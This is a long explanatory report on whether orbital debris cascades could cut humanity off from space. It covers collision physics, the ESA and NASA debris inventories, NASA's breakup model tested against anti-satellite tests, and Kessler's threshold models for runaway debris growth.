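# Orbital debris cascades and the possible loss of humanity's future in space

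## Orbits, debris and what closing off space would mean

Orbital debris is any human-made object in orbit around the Earth that no longer serves a purpose. It includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages, and fragments from explosions and collisions, down to flecks of paint. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, calculated how often objects in orbit would collide, and warned that the fragments of each collision would make later ones more likely. When collisions make fragments faster than air drag removes them, the amount of debris grows by itself. This is called a collision cascade, or popularly Kessler syndrome. Some people fear that a cascade, whether caused by war, a loss of control over satellites or a deliberate act, could make it impossible to leave the Earth and so end any human future in space. Others expect it to destroy a great many satellites but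 do little other harm.

### Speed and impact

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as it falls. In a circular orbit, its speed depends only on its distance r from the Earth's centre: v = √(GM/r), where GM, the gravitational constant times the Earth's mass, is about 398,600 km³/s². The speed drops only slightly between 300 km and 1,300 km above the ground, from 7.73 km/s to 7.21 km/s, according to the Australian website Space Academy. At either height, an orbit takes between an hour and a half and two hours.

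Two objects that share an orbit and a direction barely move relative to each other, but most objects travel in different directions. Any two circular orbits at the same height but in different planes cross at two points, on opposite sides of the Earth. Objects that reach a crossing together at an angle θ have a relative speed of 2v sin(θ/2), where v is their orbital speed. If v is 7.5 km/s, they meet at 10.6 km/s at a right angle and 15 km/s head-on. If every angle were equally common, the average would be 4v/π, or about 9.5 km/s. NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives similar figures, with an average of about 10 km/s and a maximum of about 15 km/s.

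A kilogram of material moving at 10 km/s has 50 megajoules of kinetic energy, about twelve times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Space Debris 101*, two objects that collide at such speeds seem to pass through each other and then explode.

Damage rises steeply with the size of the debris, because mass grows with the cube of the diameter. A solid aluminium ball 1 mm across weighs about 1.4 milligrams and carries some 70 joules at 10 km/s. That is less energy than most bullets carry, but it is concentrated on a spot about a millimetre wide. NASA considers debris of this size the greatest penetration risk to most robotic missions in low orbit, because it can pierce a fuel tank or a pressurised part. Smaller grains hit spacecraft routinely and do little or no damage.

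A 1 cm ball carries a thousand times as much energy, about 70 kilojoules. In an account of its impact laboratory, NASA compares a 1 cm fleck of paint to a 550-pound object moving at 60 miles per hour, which has roughly the same energy. The shielding on the International Space Station, the most heavily shielded spacecraft ever flown, can stop objects up to about 1 cm across.

A 10 cm ball would carry 70 megajoules, as much energy as 17 kg of TNT. NASA's figure is 7 kg, which is more realistic because few fragments are solid balls. Either amount can completely shatter an ordinary satellite, which specialists call a catastrophic break-up. But the US military routinely tracks objects of about this size and larger, so a working satellite can often avoid them. The space station has moved to avoid possible collisions 41 times since 1999.

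The most troublesome pieces are therefore those large enough to end a mission but too small to track from the ground, which range from about 1 mm to several centimetres. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, calls rough, attributes more than 95% of mission-ending collisions to these lethal untracked fragments. The note puts the upper limit for such fragments at 1 cm and treats everything larger as trackable. This overstates what can be tracked, since routine tracking generally starts at about 10 cm.

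### What is in orbit now

Low Earth orbit is the region up to 2,000 km above the ground. Navigation satellites orbit at around 20,000 km, and many communications and weather satellites sit in the geostationary ring near 35,800 km, where a satellite keeps pace with Earth's rotation. Most satellites and most debris are in low Earth orbit, and every rocket that leaves the planet has to cross it.

The European Space Agency (ESA) publishes the fullest yearly inventory. The 1 May edition of its *Annual Space Environment Report* (ESA 2026) listed 44,964 objects around the Earth at the end of 2025. Of these, 25,060 stay within low Earth orbit and about 4,100 more pass through it on longer paths. Those that stay include 14,906 satellites, working and dead, 957 rocket stages, and some 8,300 fragments that analysts have traced to a particular break-up. The rest are covers, adapters and unexplained pieces.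 The figures count only objects that a radar or telescope has followed or that launch records show to be there. NASA put the American catalogue at just over 34,000 objects in August 2026, while ESA merges American data with a Russian catalogue and its own records.

ESA estimates the mass of objects in orbit partly from records, using the design values for each satellite and rocket stage. The total is 15,883 tonnes, including 8,750 tonnes in low Earth orbit. Nobody has weighed the fragments, but they add almost nothing to the total, so it is best read as the mass of intact objects that future collisions could break up.

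There is no full count of objects smaller than 10 cm, so ESA estimates their numbers with a statistical model named MASTER. Its total for objects larger than 10 cm also comes from the model, which is why it exceeds the number tracked. The May report used the model's population for August 2024. ESA has since posted estimates for February 2026 on its statistics page.

| Size | ESA model, August 2024 | ESA model, February 2026 | Effect on a satellite |
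|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 54,000 | 68,450 | Can shatter it; often avoidable |
| 1 cm to 10 cm | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | Usually ends the mission; mostly untracked |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 130 million | 230 million | Can end the mission by piercing a vital part |

The figures cover all orbits, and the top row includes working satellites. The bottom row is the least reliable, so any conclusion that depends on the smallest fragments is also uncertain. That row rose by three-quarters in eighteen months, and ESA does not say how much of the rise came from new debris and how much from changes to the model. NASA estimates that there are 100 million pieces of millimetre-sized debris. Forethought cites two models that differ a hundredfold on the density of pieces over 1 mm in the busiest low orbits.

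The counts have also changed. On 2 November 2026 ESA reported about 47,360 tracked objects, 15,800 working satellites and more than 17,500 tonnes of material in orbit. More than 10,000 of the working satellites belong to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network (Whitt, 2026, *Space is getting crowded. Here's the latest satellite report*). Operators launched over 4,000 satellites in 2025. ESA (2026) also reissued the May report on 8 September, after announcing that its forecasts in particular needed an update. In a summary of the new edition, ESA (2026) described the growth it now projects for low orbit as "a runaway effect".

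Working satellites cluster between 400 and 600 km, while debris is densest between about 750 and 1,000 km, where the air is too thin to bring it down soon. By NASA's rule of thumb, debris below 600 km falls back within several years, debris at 800 km often takes centuries, and debris above 1,000 km stays up for a thousand years or more. But at around 550 km, ESA (2025) found that the amount of threatening debris was of the same order of magnitude as the number of active satellites.

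Even so, low Earth orbit is almost empty. Its volume is about 1.4 trillion cubic kilometres, so each of the 25,060 objects has on average a cube of space 380 km on a side. Collisions happen because the objects are constantly moving through the same shell of space. A satellite at 7.5 km/s covers nearly 240 million kilometres in a year, more than one and a half times the distance to the Sun.

### The fear and the reply to it

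The idea that debris could trap humanity on Earth has reached a wide audience. Kornaraki's (2026) article for HuffPost Greece, *Διαστημικά σκουπίδια* ("Space junk"), asks in its headline whether we might trap ourselves on our own planet. In Freethink's spaceflight newsletter, *T-Minus*, John Crassidis, an aerospace engineer at the University at Buffalo who helps US agencies monitor debris, said he expects a full cascade to make low Earth orbit useless, because so many satellites would be hit that launching them would no longer pay. If it came with today's technology, he said, "we're screwed". *T-Minus* added that, depending on how high the risk became, crewed flights might be too dangerous, which would end visits to the Moon or beyond, and that the debris could take thousands of years to fall.

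A stronger case for the fear than any of them made would start from the fact that every route off the planet passes through low Earth orbit. Fragments in its upper part outlast any government. No one today can clear small debris in bulk, and anyone who tried would first have to launch the equipment through it. Each rocket lost on the way up could add more fragments. Past some density, then, a civilisation that had let the debris build up could no longer get through it to clear it.

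The claim that debris could close off space is weakest on how dense the debris would have to be. Richard Linares, an astrodynamicist at MIT, told Jon Kelvey of *Aerospace America* that people would not be "locked in" on Earth even if collisions filled the higher orbits with millions upon millions of pieces. Spacecraft bound for deep space would cross those orbits too quickly for the debris to stop them. Forethought puts the crossing at about eight minutes and compares it to running across a highway where fast cars drive in both directions, spaced a few kilometres apart. The runner will probably be fine, but someone who spends days driving along the same road probably will not.

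Linares can imagine a cascade leading to a future in which operators lose half their satellites and have no reason to launch more. He and Crassidis largely agree on that point, and they could both be right, since Crassidis was talking about the value of low orbit and Linares about leaving Earth. Mark Matney of NASA's debris office disagrees with them about satellites. He told Kelvey that no altitude would become unusable and that he expects "a gradual degradation that's going to cost everybody more money".

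### Loss of use, loss of passage, permanent closure

Much of the confusion comes from the name. Kessler himself complained in 2010, as Kelvey notes, that the term had become popular "without ever having a strict definition". ESA's usage shows the result. In the May 2026 report, ESA describes a chain reaction that would make spaceflight "too hazardous to conduct"; a year earlier, ESA had written only of certain orbits becoming unusable. A cascade is a process, and it could end in any of three outcomes, or in none of them:

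- **Loss of use:** operators can no longer run satellites in a region at an acceptable cost.
- **Loss of passage:** rockets can no longer cross the region to leave the Earth.
- **Permanent closure:** rockets cannot cross, and neither time nor effort would ever change that.

Nearly all the published evidence concerns loss of use. Forecasts of collisions, counts of avoidance manoeuvres and records of damaged satellites all describe objects that stay in orbit for years. Estimating loss of passage also requires knowing how many fragments lie along a rocket's path, how large the rocket is, how long it takes to cross and what its skin can withstand. Debris that wrecks most satellites within a few years might destroy very few rockets, because each rocket crosses it in a few minutes. ESA mentions keeping low orbits safe for explorers to pass through, but does not say how much debris would prevent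 safe passage.

Passage could also be lost without a cascade. A state might practise launch denial, deliberately stopping others from launching into or through orbit. It could do this by releasing material already in small pieces, so proof that cascades are slow or mild would not rule it out.

Even if debris blocked passage to space, the closure would not necessarily be permanent. Suppose that debris destroyed most departing rockets for fifty years. During that time, drag would keep clearing the lower altitudes, and engineers could work on better shields or ways of removing debris. The closure would be permanent only if the debris lasted or renewed itself and every remedy failed for as long as people kept trying. A temporary closure might still do permanent harm if some regime or power used the interval to fix the course of the future, a condition known as lock-in. This is a claim about politics,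 so debris models cannot support it.

A judgement on the fear therefore needs a chain of estimates:

1. How many fragments of each size does a given event make?
2. Do those fragments cause further collisions faster than drag removes debris?
3. How long do they stay up at each altitude?
4. How dangerous are they to a satellite over years, and to a rocket over minutes?
5. Who could cause a large enough event, through war, a nuclear explosion in orbit or a deliberate release, and how likely is it?
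6. Could anyone remove the debris, and how fast?
7. What would humanity lose in the long run from a closure of that length?

Imagine a war that shatters 200 satellites of 600 kg each at 550 km, and 20 derelicts (dead satellites or spent rocket stages that can no longer steer) of 3 tonnes each at 850 km. The satellites circle at 7.6 km/s in the band where most working spacecraft fly, and the derelicts at 7.4 km/s in the band where debris is thickest. Together they weigh 180 tonnes, about 2% of the mass that ESA listed in low Earth orbit at the end of 2025. That is far more than ordinary accidents destroy. In 2025, a quiet year, ESA recorded only one break-up in low Earth orbit, of a satellite weighing 530 kg.

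## Estimating how much debris a destroyed satellite makes

The imagined war used as the worked example breaks up 180 tonnes of hardware. The danger depends on how many pieces that mass becomes and how large they are. Most long-range forecasts take these numbers from NASA's standard break-up model, which Johnson, Krisko and colleagues set out in *NASA's new breakup model of evolve 4.0* (2001). The model is a set of formulas, fitted to laboratory impacts and to radar records of objects that broke up in orbit, that give the fragments' sizes, the speeds at which they fly off, and their area-to-mass ratios. An object's area-to-mass ratio is its cross-section divided by its mass, and the higher it is, the faster drag brings the object down.

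### The break-up model

In laboratory tests, the whole target shatters, which is called a catastrophic break-up, when the impact energy reaches about 40 joules per gram of target (Liou, Clark and colleagues, *DebriSat*, a 2013 plan for a new impact experiment). Forty joules would warm a gram of aluminium by only about 45 °C, but a hypervelocity impact delivers the energy as a shock wave in well under a millisecond.

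A kilogram of projectile at 10 km/s carries 50 megajoules, enough to shatter 1,250 kg of target. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Kessler and Anz-Meador, 2001) uses this ratio. At this ratio, a 0.48 kg fragment can shatter a 600 kg satellite, and a 2.4 kg fragment can shatter a 3-tonne derelict. A solid aluminium ball of 0.48 kg is only 7 cm across, so some pieces that can shatter a satellite are too small for routine tracking.

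Weapons easily exceed the threshold. An interceptor moving at 7 km/s relative to its target needs to weigh only about 1 kg to shatter a 600 kg satellite, or 5 kg to shatter a 3-tonne derelict, if it hits the main body.

For a collision above the threshold, the number of fragments larger than a given size is:

N(larger than L) = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71

Here M is the combined mass of the two objects in kilograms, and L is the size of a fragment in metres, averaged over its length, width and height. The formula has no term for speed, so once an impact has enough energy to shatter the target, extra energy doesn't change the number of fragments the model predicts.

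The exponent of L means that there are 51 times as many fragments over 1 cm as over 10 cm. If all fragments had the same shape and density, the fragments in each tenfold size range would hold about a twentieth as much mass as those in the next larger range. The few largest pieces therefore hold nearly all the mass. The exponent of M means that doubling the mass raises the count by only 68%. Five 600 kg satellites therefore make about 3,100 fragments over 10 cm, compared with about 2,100 from a single 3-tonne object.

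In the model, light fragments also leave faster than heavy ones. For collisions, the typical speed in metres per second is about 800 × (A/m)^0.9, where A/m is the area-to-mass ratio in square metres per kilogram. A flimsy piece with a ratio of 0.1 leaves at about 100 m/s, and a compact one with a ratio of 0.01 at about 13 m/s. A third of the pieces differ from the typical speed by more than a factor of 2.5. At 550 km, a push of 100 m/s in the direction of flight raises the opposite side of the orbit by about 370 km, while one of 13 m/s raises it by less than 50 km. The heaviest fragments therefore stay close to the altitude of the break-up. Lewis and Kessler confirmed this from tracking data in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, a 2025 update of the earlier paper.

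### Checking the formula against real break-ups

Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed their own satellites to test anti-satellite weapons. The only accidental collision between two intact satellites happened in February 2009, when the working American satellite Iridium 33 struck the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 over Siberia at about 11.5 km/s. These events allow a direct test of the formula.

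Most of the masses and altitudes below come from Lewis and Kessler. The debris count for China's Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite, comes from Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* gives the counts for USA-193, a failed reconnaissance satellite, and Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet one. The count for India's Microsat-R comes from the tracking website Orbital Radar and is the least certain. The formula's figures include the interceptor's mass where an estimate exists.

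| Event | Mass of satellite | Altitude | Pieces catalogued | Formula, over 10 cm | Still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solwind, US test, 1985 | 850 kg | 525 km | 285 | 820 | None |
| Fengyun-1C, Chinese test, 2007 | 750 kg | 865 km | 3,536 | 1,140 | Most, but at most 78% |
| USA-193, US shoot-down, 2008 | About 2,300 kg | About 250 km | About 175 | 1,700 | None |
| Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, accident, 2009 | 700 kg and 900 kg | 780 km | 2,375 | 1,300 | Many, some for centuries |
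| Microsat-R, Indian test, 2019 | 740 kg | 274 km | About 400 | 730 | Few or none |
| Cosmos 1408, Russian test, 2021 | 1,750 kg | 485 km | Over 1,500 | 1,430 | Under half |

The formula is most accurate for Cosmos 1408. In *Challenges in Orbital Debris Modeling*, Smith, Folcik and Linares examined the first passes of its debris over Space Fence, an American radar that can detect objects of 1 to 2 cm in low orbit, and established tracks for 1,665 pieces. The area-to-mass ratios of pieces over 10 cm matched the model closely, but the debris flew apart more slowly than the model predicts. The mismatch may be partly due to the inputs, since the mass of the Russian interceptor is not public and Smith and colleagues used that of an American one instead.

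The low counts for USA-193 and Microsat-R are poor evidence against the formula, because many fragments from a breakup at about 250 km re-enter before anyone can identify them and work out their orbits. Solwind is a fairer test, because Kessler and Anz-Meador considered the catalogue of its fragments nearly complete. But they noted that objects as small as 15 cm were difficult to catalogue with the radars of the time. If only fragments over 15 cm are counted, the formula gives about 400, roughly 1.4 times the 285 found.

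Fengyun-1C left three times as many trackable pieces as the formula gives. Liou and colleagues found that the shortfall remained when they compared only fragments between 10 and 20 cm, so it can't be explained by trackers counting smaller pieces. There was also a large excess of very light fragments, with area-to-mass ratios above about 0.3 square metres per kilogram. They thought these were probably pieces of composite material, solar panel and insulating foil. The satellite carried about 13 square metres of such foil and two solar panels of 6 square metres each.

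The energy of the impact may also explain why the Chinese test produced more debris than the formula predicts. The interceptor weighed an estimated 600 kg and struck at about 9 km/s, so it delivered some 800 times the energy needed to shatter the satellite, and the formula doesn't account for the excess. The 2009 collision is evidence against this explanation, because it delivered even more energy per gram, yet Iridium 33 left about as many trackable pieces as the formula predicts.

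The model predicted about 700 fragments over 10 cm from Iridium 33 and about 840 from Cosmos 2251. Lewis and Kessler estimated masses for 621 catalogued pieces of Iridium 33 and 1,647 of Cosmos 2251, together 95% of the total. Iridium 33's count was therefore close to the prediction, while Cosmos 2251 made about twice as many pieces as predicted. Liou and colleagues found that the model described the area-to-mass ratios of the Cosmos fragments well, but was wrong by about a factor of three for those of Iridium 33, a newer satellite with many lightweight composite parts.

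Lewis and Kessler suspect that part of Iridium 33 may have escaped the collision. The satellite's mass is also uncertain. *Space Sustainability* (2026), a book chapter from the Swiss university EPFL, gives about 560 kg, which would lower the formula's total for the collision by only 7%.

The measurements also have errors. Trackers infer a fragment's size from the strength of its radar echo, and Lewis and Kessler warn that this can make pieces a few tens of centimetres across appear up to half their true size. Their mass estimates for the catalogued Solwind fragments add up to 1,169 kg, but the satellite weighed 850 kg. Their estimates for the Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 fragments add up to only a little over half the mass of the original satellites, even after a correction for size. These errors matter because halving the minimum size counted more than triples the number of fragments the formula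 gives.

### Why altitude mattered more than the number of pieces

Cosmos 1408 was more than twice as heavy as Fengyun-1C, and its destruction added over 1,500 trackable pieces to the busiest part of low orbit. But it broke up at about 485 km, where the air is dense enough to bring most debris down quickly. Most of the fragments had re-entered by September 2025, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025). The Solwind test, 40 km higher, left 285 catalogued pieces, and only 8 were still in orbit in January 1998, a little over twelve years later.

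Fengyun-1C broke up at 865 km, and Orbital Radar lists most of its debris as still in orbit. At most 78% of its 3,536 pieces can still be there, because Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts only 2,773 pieces in orbit from all the weapon tests by the four countries, out of 6,904 catalogued. A year earlier, Secure World Foundation's *Counterspace is a Growth Industry* (2025) counted 2,920 in orbit out of 6,851 catalogued. About 200 pieces therefore fell during the year, and trackers added 53 to the list.

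Debris from a high break-up also endangers spacecraft in lower orbits as it descends. In November 2024, almost eighteen years after the Chinese test, the International Space Station moved to avoid a Fengyun-1C fragment, according to a 2025 issue of NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News*. The station orbits at roughly half the altitude of the test.

A test at low altitude can also throw some debris upwards. Two months after the destruction of Cosmos 1408, NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* showed a few of its fragments reaching as high as 1,440 km. Fragments from the 2009 collision spread between about 200 and 1,700 km. But a piece thrown up from 485 km returns to about that height on each orbit, where the air slows it again.

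Debris from high-altitude break-ups accumulates, so a few events account for much of what is tracked today. Accidental explosions, mostly of leftover fuel or old batteries, are far more common than collisions. They caused 214 of the 282 break-ups that NASA had recorded by the end of 2024 and produced over half of all the fragments ever catalogued. But the Chinese test and the 2009 collision together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 km. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes 73% of the tracked debris now in orbit to 20 sources, including both of those events.

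### The pledges against destructive tests

In 2022, the year after the Cosmos 1408 test, the United States pledged to carry out no more destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, which fly straight up from the ground to hit a satellite. Several other states, including Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain and France, made the same pledge in the following months. Later that year the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution against such tests by a wide majority. China and Russia were among the nine states that voted against it, and India was among the nine that abstained. These three are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite in a test, and none of them has made the pledge.

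Russia's November 2021 test is the latest destructive anti-satellite test on record. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey, which covers events up to the end of February, found that states in current conflicts were using only non-destructive means against satellites, such as jamming their signals. The survey's debris count also rose by 53 pieces over the preceding year, far fewer than a new test at orbital altitude would normally produce. But four years without a test is weak evidence that the pledges are working, because states shot down only one satellite, USA-193, in the twelve years between the Chinese and Indian tests, when no general pledge was in force.

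The pledges are national promises that cover only testing and have no means of enforcement. At later UN talks on space security, some states wanted to turn them into a binding ban. Others objected that a test ban would still let states develop, deploy and use the weapons, and also wanted rules for other weapons, such as those based in space.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that states would lose little under a test ban. Interceptors built for missile defence can also hit satellites, which are easier targets because they follow predictable paths. A state can therefore check that its weapons work without destroying a satellite, by intercepting missiles or running simulations. This gives states a good reason to join the ban, but it also means the ban would barely reduce their ability to fight in orbit. Tests have produced about 6,900 catalogued pieces of debris since the start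 of the space age, and a war using the same weapons on a large scale could produce many times that number.

### How well the formula suits modern satellites

The model's figures for small fragments rest largely on a single 1992 test, in which American researchers fired a 150 g aluminium ball at about 6 km/s into a Transit navigation satellite, a 34.5 kg craft built in the 1960s. They had removed its solar cells, and it had no insulating foil. They measured only about a tenth of the fragments individually.

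In 2014 NASA and the US Department of Defense repeated the experiment with DebriSat, a 56 kg satellite built for the purpose. Its designers surveyed satellites launched into low orbit between 1997 and 2011 and copied their typical parts, including carbon-fibre panels, solar panels and foil. A gun fired a 570 g projectile at 6.8 km/s, which delivered about six times the energy needed to shatter the target. Foam panels around the chamber caught the fragments.

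For this impact, the formula predicts 85,000 fragments of 2 mm or more, and the Defense Department's model predicts about 165,000. Both are too low, since Cowardin, Matney and colleagues (2025) reported in *DebriSat Updates via NASA's SSBM and DOD's IMPACT Breakup Models* that the team has collected over 295,000. Researchers are still measuring the fragments, and neither model yet includes the results.

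DebriSat and Fengyun-1C both suggest that a satellite with a lot of composite, foil and solar panel makes more than three times as many fragments as the formula predicts. The excess appears at a fragment size of 2 mm for DebriSat and 10 cm for Fengyun-1C, so a similar error at 1 cm is plausible. Iridium 33 is an exception, at least among its trackable pieces. Another difficulty is that DebriSat imitated only designs older than the large internet constellations, whose satellites now make up most of the working spacecraft in low orbit.

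Some of the extra pieces are less dangerous than the rest. A flake of foil weighs less than a solid fragment of the same width, so it carries less energy, and drag removes it sooner. A count three times too low may therefore understate the danger by less than a factor of three, especially some years after the event.

There is even less evidence for rocket stages, which are a large share of the heaviest derelicts. Researchers also fired a projectile into a 17 kg model of a stage in 2014, but Lewis and Kessler had no fragment data from that test. Kessler and Anz-Meador had instead used 3,605 fragments from 15 stages that exploded in orbit. If collisions break up stages the way explosions do, each stage makes about 50 pieces heavy enough to shatter another stage, compared with about 90 from a satellite, and the stage's pieces fall sooner.

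### The worked case

For a 600 kg satellite, M^0.75 is about 121, so the formula gives 0.1 × 121 × 51, or about 620 fragments over 10 cm, and about 32,000 over 1 cm. A 3-tonne derelict makes about 2,080 fragments over 10 cm and 107,000 over 1 cm. The table adds up the fragments from all 200 satellites and 20 derelicts and compares the totals with ESA's model of the debris population in February 2026.

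| Size | 200 satellites at 550 km | 20 derelicts at 850 km | Total | In orbit now (ESA model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 124,000 | 42,000 | 166,000 | 68,000 |
| Over 1 cm | 6.4 million | 2.1 million | 8.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Over 1 mm | 330 million | 110 million | 440 million | 230 million |

The war would thus make more than five times as many fragments over 1 cm as there are now in all orbits, and would more than triple the number of objects over 10 cm. The new trackable pieces would number 24 times the catalogued debris from all weapon tests so far. The comparison with ESA's figures understates the change in the two bands where the fighting took place, because those figures include objects at all altitudes out to the geostationary ring and beyond.

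Three-quarters of the new fragments over 1 cm start at 550 km, although the derelicts at 850 km account for a third of the mass. After the first few years, fragments from the derelicts may matter more because debris stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes. Debris from Fengyun-1C has mattered more than debris from Cosmos 1408 for the same reason.

Some of the pieces would be heavy enough to destroy other satellites. Lewis and Kessler found that six break-ups, in orbit and in the laboratory, each produced between 25 and 145 fragments massive enough to shatter another object like the original, with a median of 112. At the median, the war would leave about 22,400 such fragments near 550 km and 2,200 near 850 km. If all the derelicts were rocket stages, which have a lower figure of 50, the number near 850 km would fall to about 1,000.

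The total of 8.5 million could be wrong by a factor of three or more. There would be about 26 to 30 million fragments over 1 cm if the satellites and derelicts broke up as Fengyun-1C and DebriSat did, and about 6 million if they broke up as Solwind did. The evidence from modern materials suggests that the total is more likely to be too low than too high. The figure for fragments over 1 mm is even less reliable, because the formula has already predicted far too few fragments at 2 mm.

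## Judging whether the debris will multiply by itself

The imagined war would leave about 24,600 fragments heavy enough to shatter another satellite or derelict. Debris multiplies by itself if the fragments of one break-up cause, on average, at least one more break-up before air drag brings them down. Researchers have studied this condition for almost fifty years, with methods ranging from a single equation to simulations that follow every catalogued object.

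### The 1978 forecast

In *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*, Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978) applied to satellites reasoning that astronomers had used for the asteroid belt. Two objects that pass through the same distance from the Earth will eventually collide. Their fragments add to the number of objects in that region, so the next collision comes sooner. Kessler and Cour-Palais forecast that random collisions would become an important source of debris around the year 2000, and that debris would then grow exponentially even if operators removed as much from orbit as they launched.

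The forecast depends on collisions increasing with the square of the number of objects in orbit, because each collision needs two objects. Debris from explosions increases only in proportion to that number. *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009) explains that if the number of satellites and rocket stages doubles, explosions double and collisions quadruple. The 1978 paper estimated 0.013 catastrophic collisions a year from a catalogue of 3,866 objects. By 2009 the catalogue held about 13,000, and Kessler's estimate had risen to 0.13 a year, or about one every eight years.

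The catalogue grew by about 300 objects a year, slightly less than the slowest growth that the 1978 paper considered. Assuming that slowest growth, the paper predicted two collisions between catalogued objects by 2009, both catastrophic. There were four, but only the crash of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 was catastrophic. In one of the others, in 1996, a rocket fragment cut a stabilising boom off the French satellite Cerise. A 2010 paper by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, also called *The Kessler Syndrome*, found that the forecast would have closely matched the observed collision rate if it had assumed a collision area 50% larger.

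The forecast for small debris was also close, but partly by luck. The amounts NASA has measured since 1990 are similar to those predicted, although most of the material came from explosions, paint flecks, rocket exhaust and leaking reactor coolant, and very little came from collisions.

No two intact satellites have collided by accident since 2009. At Kessler's rate, about two more catastrophic collisions should have happened by now. The lack of collisions between intact satellites is only weak evidence that his rate was too high, because the rate also includes collisions with catalogued fragments, and because many satellites now steer out of the way.

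Kessler thought a cascade would take much longer than days or months. At the densities of 2010, Kessler and colleagues wrote, collisions would need decades to change the amount of small debris significantly, and much longer to come near to cutting the Earth off from space. They were responding to an episode of the Japanese animated series *Planetes* that describes billions of pieces appearing and cutting off the Earth in a very short time. But Kessler allowed that large constellations, solar power stations in orbit or anti-satellite warfare could create conditions in which one failed satellite causes many others to fail in much less than a year. He gave no calculation for this, but large constellations now exist.

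### A model in one equation

The simplest model of a cascade counts all objects above a certain size, say 10 cm, as one population N:

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

Here L is the number of objects launched each year, λ is the share of objects that drag or disposal removes each year, and β measures how readily collisions add new objects. Kessler's rate of 0.13 collisions a year among 13,000 objects, with about 1,300 new fragments per collision, gives a β of about one in a million.

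The population is steady when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at two levels:

N = (λ ± √(λ² − 4βL)) / 2β

The lower level is stable, so a population pushed slightly away from it returns. The upper level is a tipping point, above which launches and collisions together add objects faster than drag removes them. As launches increase, the two levels move closer together, and they meet when the launch rate L reaches λ²/4β. Above that rate, no steady level exists and the population grows without limit. Even with no launches, the population grows without limit if it starts above λ/β.

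| | 5% removed a year (λ = 0.05) | 12% removed a year (λ = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in orbit | 20 years | About 8 years |
| Most launched objects a year without a runaway | 625 | 3,600 |
| Tipping point with no launches | 50,000 objects | 120,000 objects |

If each year 12% of objects leave and operators launch 3,000, the population settles near 35,000 and the tipping point is about 84,000. The launch limit grows with the square of λ, the fraction of objects that leave each year, so removing objects twice as fast quadruples the limit.

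Operators launched over 4,000 satellites in 2025, more than either limit allows. But the equation is too crude for this to prove that low orbit is running away. If the war added its 166,000 fragments over 10 cm to the steady population of 35,000, the equation would give an infinite number of objects after about seven years, which is impossible.

The result is absurd partly because the equation treats all objects the same, so a collision between two 10 cm fragments makes as many new pieces as one between two satellites. The equation also uses a single value of λ for altitudes where debris falls within months and altitudes where it stays for centuries. It also assumes that working satellites collide as often as dead ones, even though working satellites can steer.

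The equation also adds fragments without accounting for the mass they come from. Low Earth orbit held only 8,750 tonnes of material at the end of 2025, so a real cascade would slow down as it used up the large objects. But Kessler (1991) argued in *Collisional Cascading* that by the time collisions had broken up enough large objects to stop the growth, the region would probably be too hostile to use.

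### The critical number of intact objects

Kessler and Anz-Meador dealt with size and altitude in 2001 by separating intact objects from fragments and looking at one altitude at a time. Their formula gives the runaway threshold, which is the number of intact objects above a given altitude at which fragments begin to grow without limit:

N_R = 4πa³V₀ρC_D / (N₀ × W × (m/A) × V × σ_f)

Lewis and Kessler kept the formula in 2025 but revised several of the values, using the collisions and weapon tests since 2001.

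| Term | Meaning | 2001 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and V₀ | Distance from the Earth's centre, and orbital speed there | Set by altitude | Set by altitude |
| ρ | Density of the air | Set by altitude | Set by altitude |
| C_D | Drag coefficient, for how strongly air slows an object | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| N₀ | Fragments from one break-up that are heavy enough to shatter another object | 90 | 112 |
| W | Allowance for slightly oval orbits | 1.1 | 1.1 |
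| m/A | Mass of those fragments per square metre of cross-section | 125 kg/m² | 102 kg/m² |
| V | Average relative speed | 7.5 km/s | 7.5 km/s |
| σ_f | Target area that an intact object presents to a fragment | 14 m² | 18 m² |

The numerator describes how fast drag clears fragments away. The denominator describes how many dangerous fragments a break-up makes, how slowly they fall for their size, and how soon they hit a target. When the number of intact objects equals N_R, each break-up causes one more on average, just as an epidemic holds steady when each patient infects one other person.

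A second formula gives the unstable threshold, above which fragments increase but eventually level off:

N_U = N_R × σ_f / (σ_f + kσ_i)

Here σ_i is the collision area of two intact objects, 60 m² in the 2025 revision, and k is the current ratio of intact objects to dangerous fragments, assumed to be 2 in both papers. With these values, the unstable threshold is 13% of the runaway threshold.

Using the catalogue of February 1999, Kessler and Anz-Meador found that the region between altitudes of 600 and 1,000 km was unstable, and that the part between 800 and 970 km exceeded the runaway threshold. A second runaway region lay between 1,300 and 1,420 km. But if rocket stages break up the way exploding stages do, they contribute little to a cascade. In a best case that left them out, no altitude below 1,020 km exceeded the runaway threshold.

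They also calculated how fast the debris would multiply between 900 and 1,000 km. In the runaway case, with 400 intact objects, the number of dangerous fragments took about 100 years to double, then kept rising. In the best case, it levelled off at about twice its starting value after a few thousand years. "Runaway" therefore means that growth would continue indefinitely, though it can be slow by human standards. Doubling the number of intact objects could make the growth ten times faster.

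The number of fragments would never become infinite either. The formula assumes that the number of intact objects stays constant, which would require someone to replace every object destroyed in a collision. Kessler and colleagues therefore interpret the threshold as a practical limit on how many objects people can keep in orbit without adding to the small debris.

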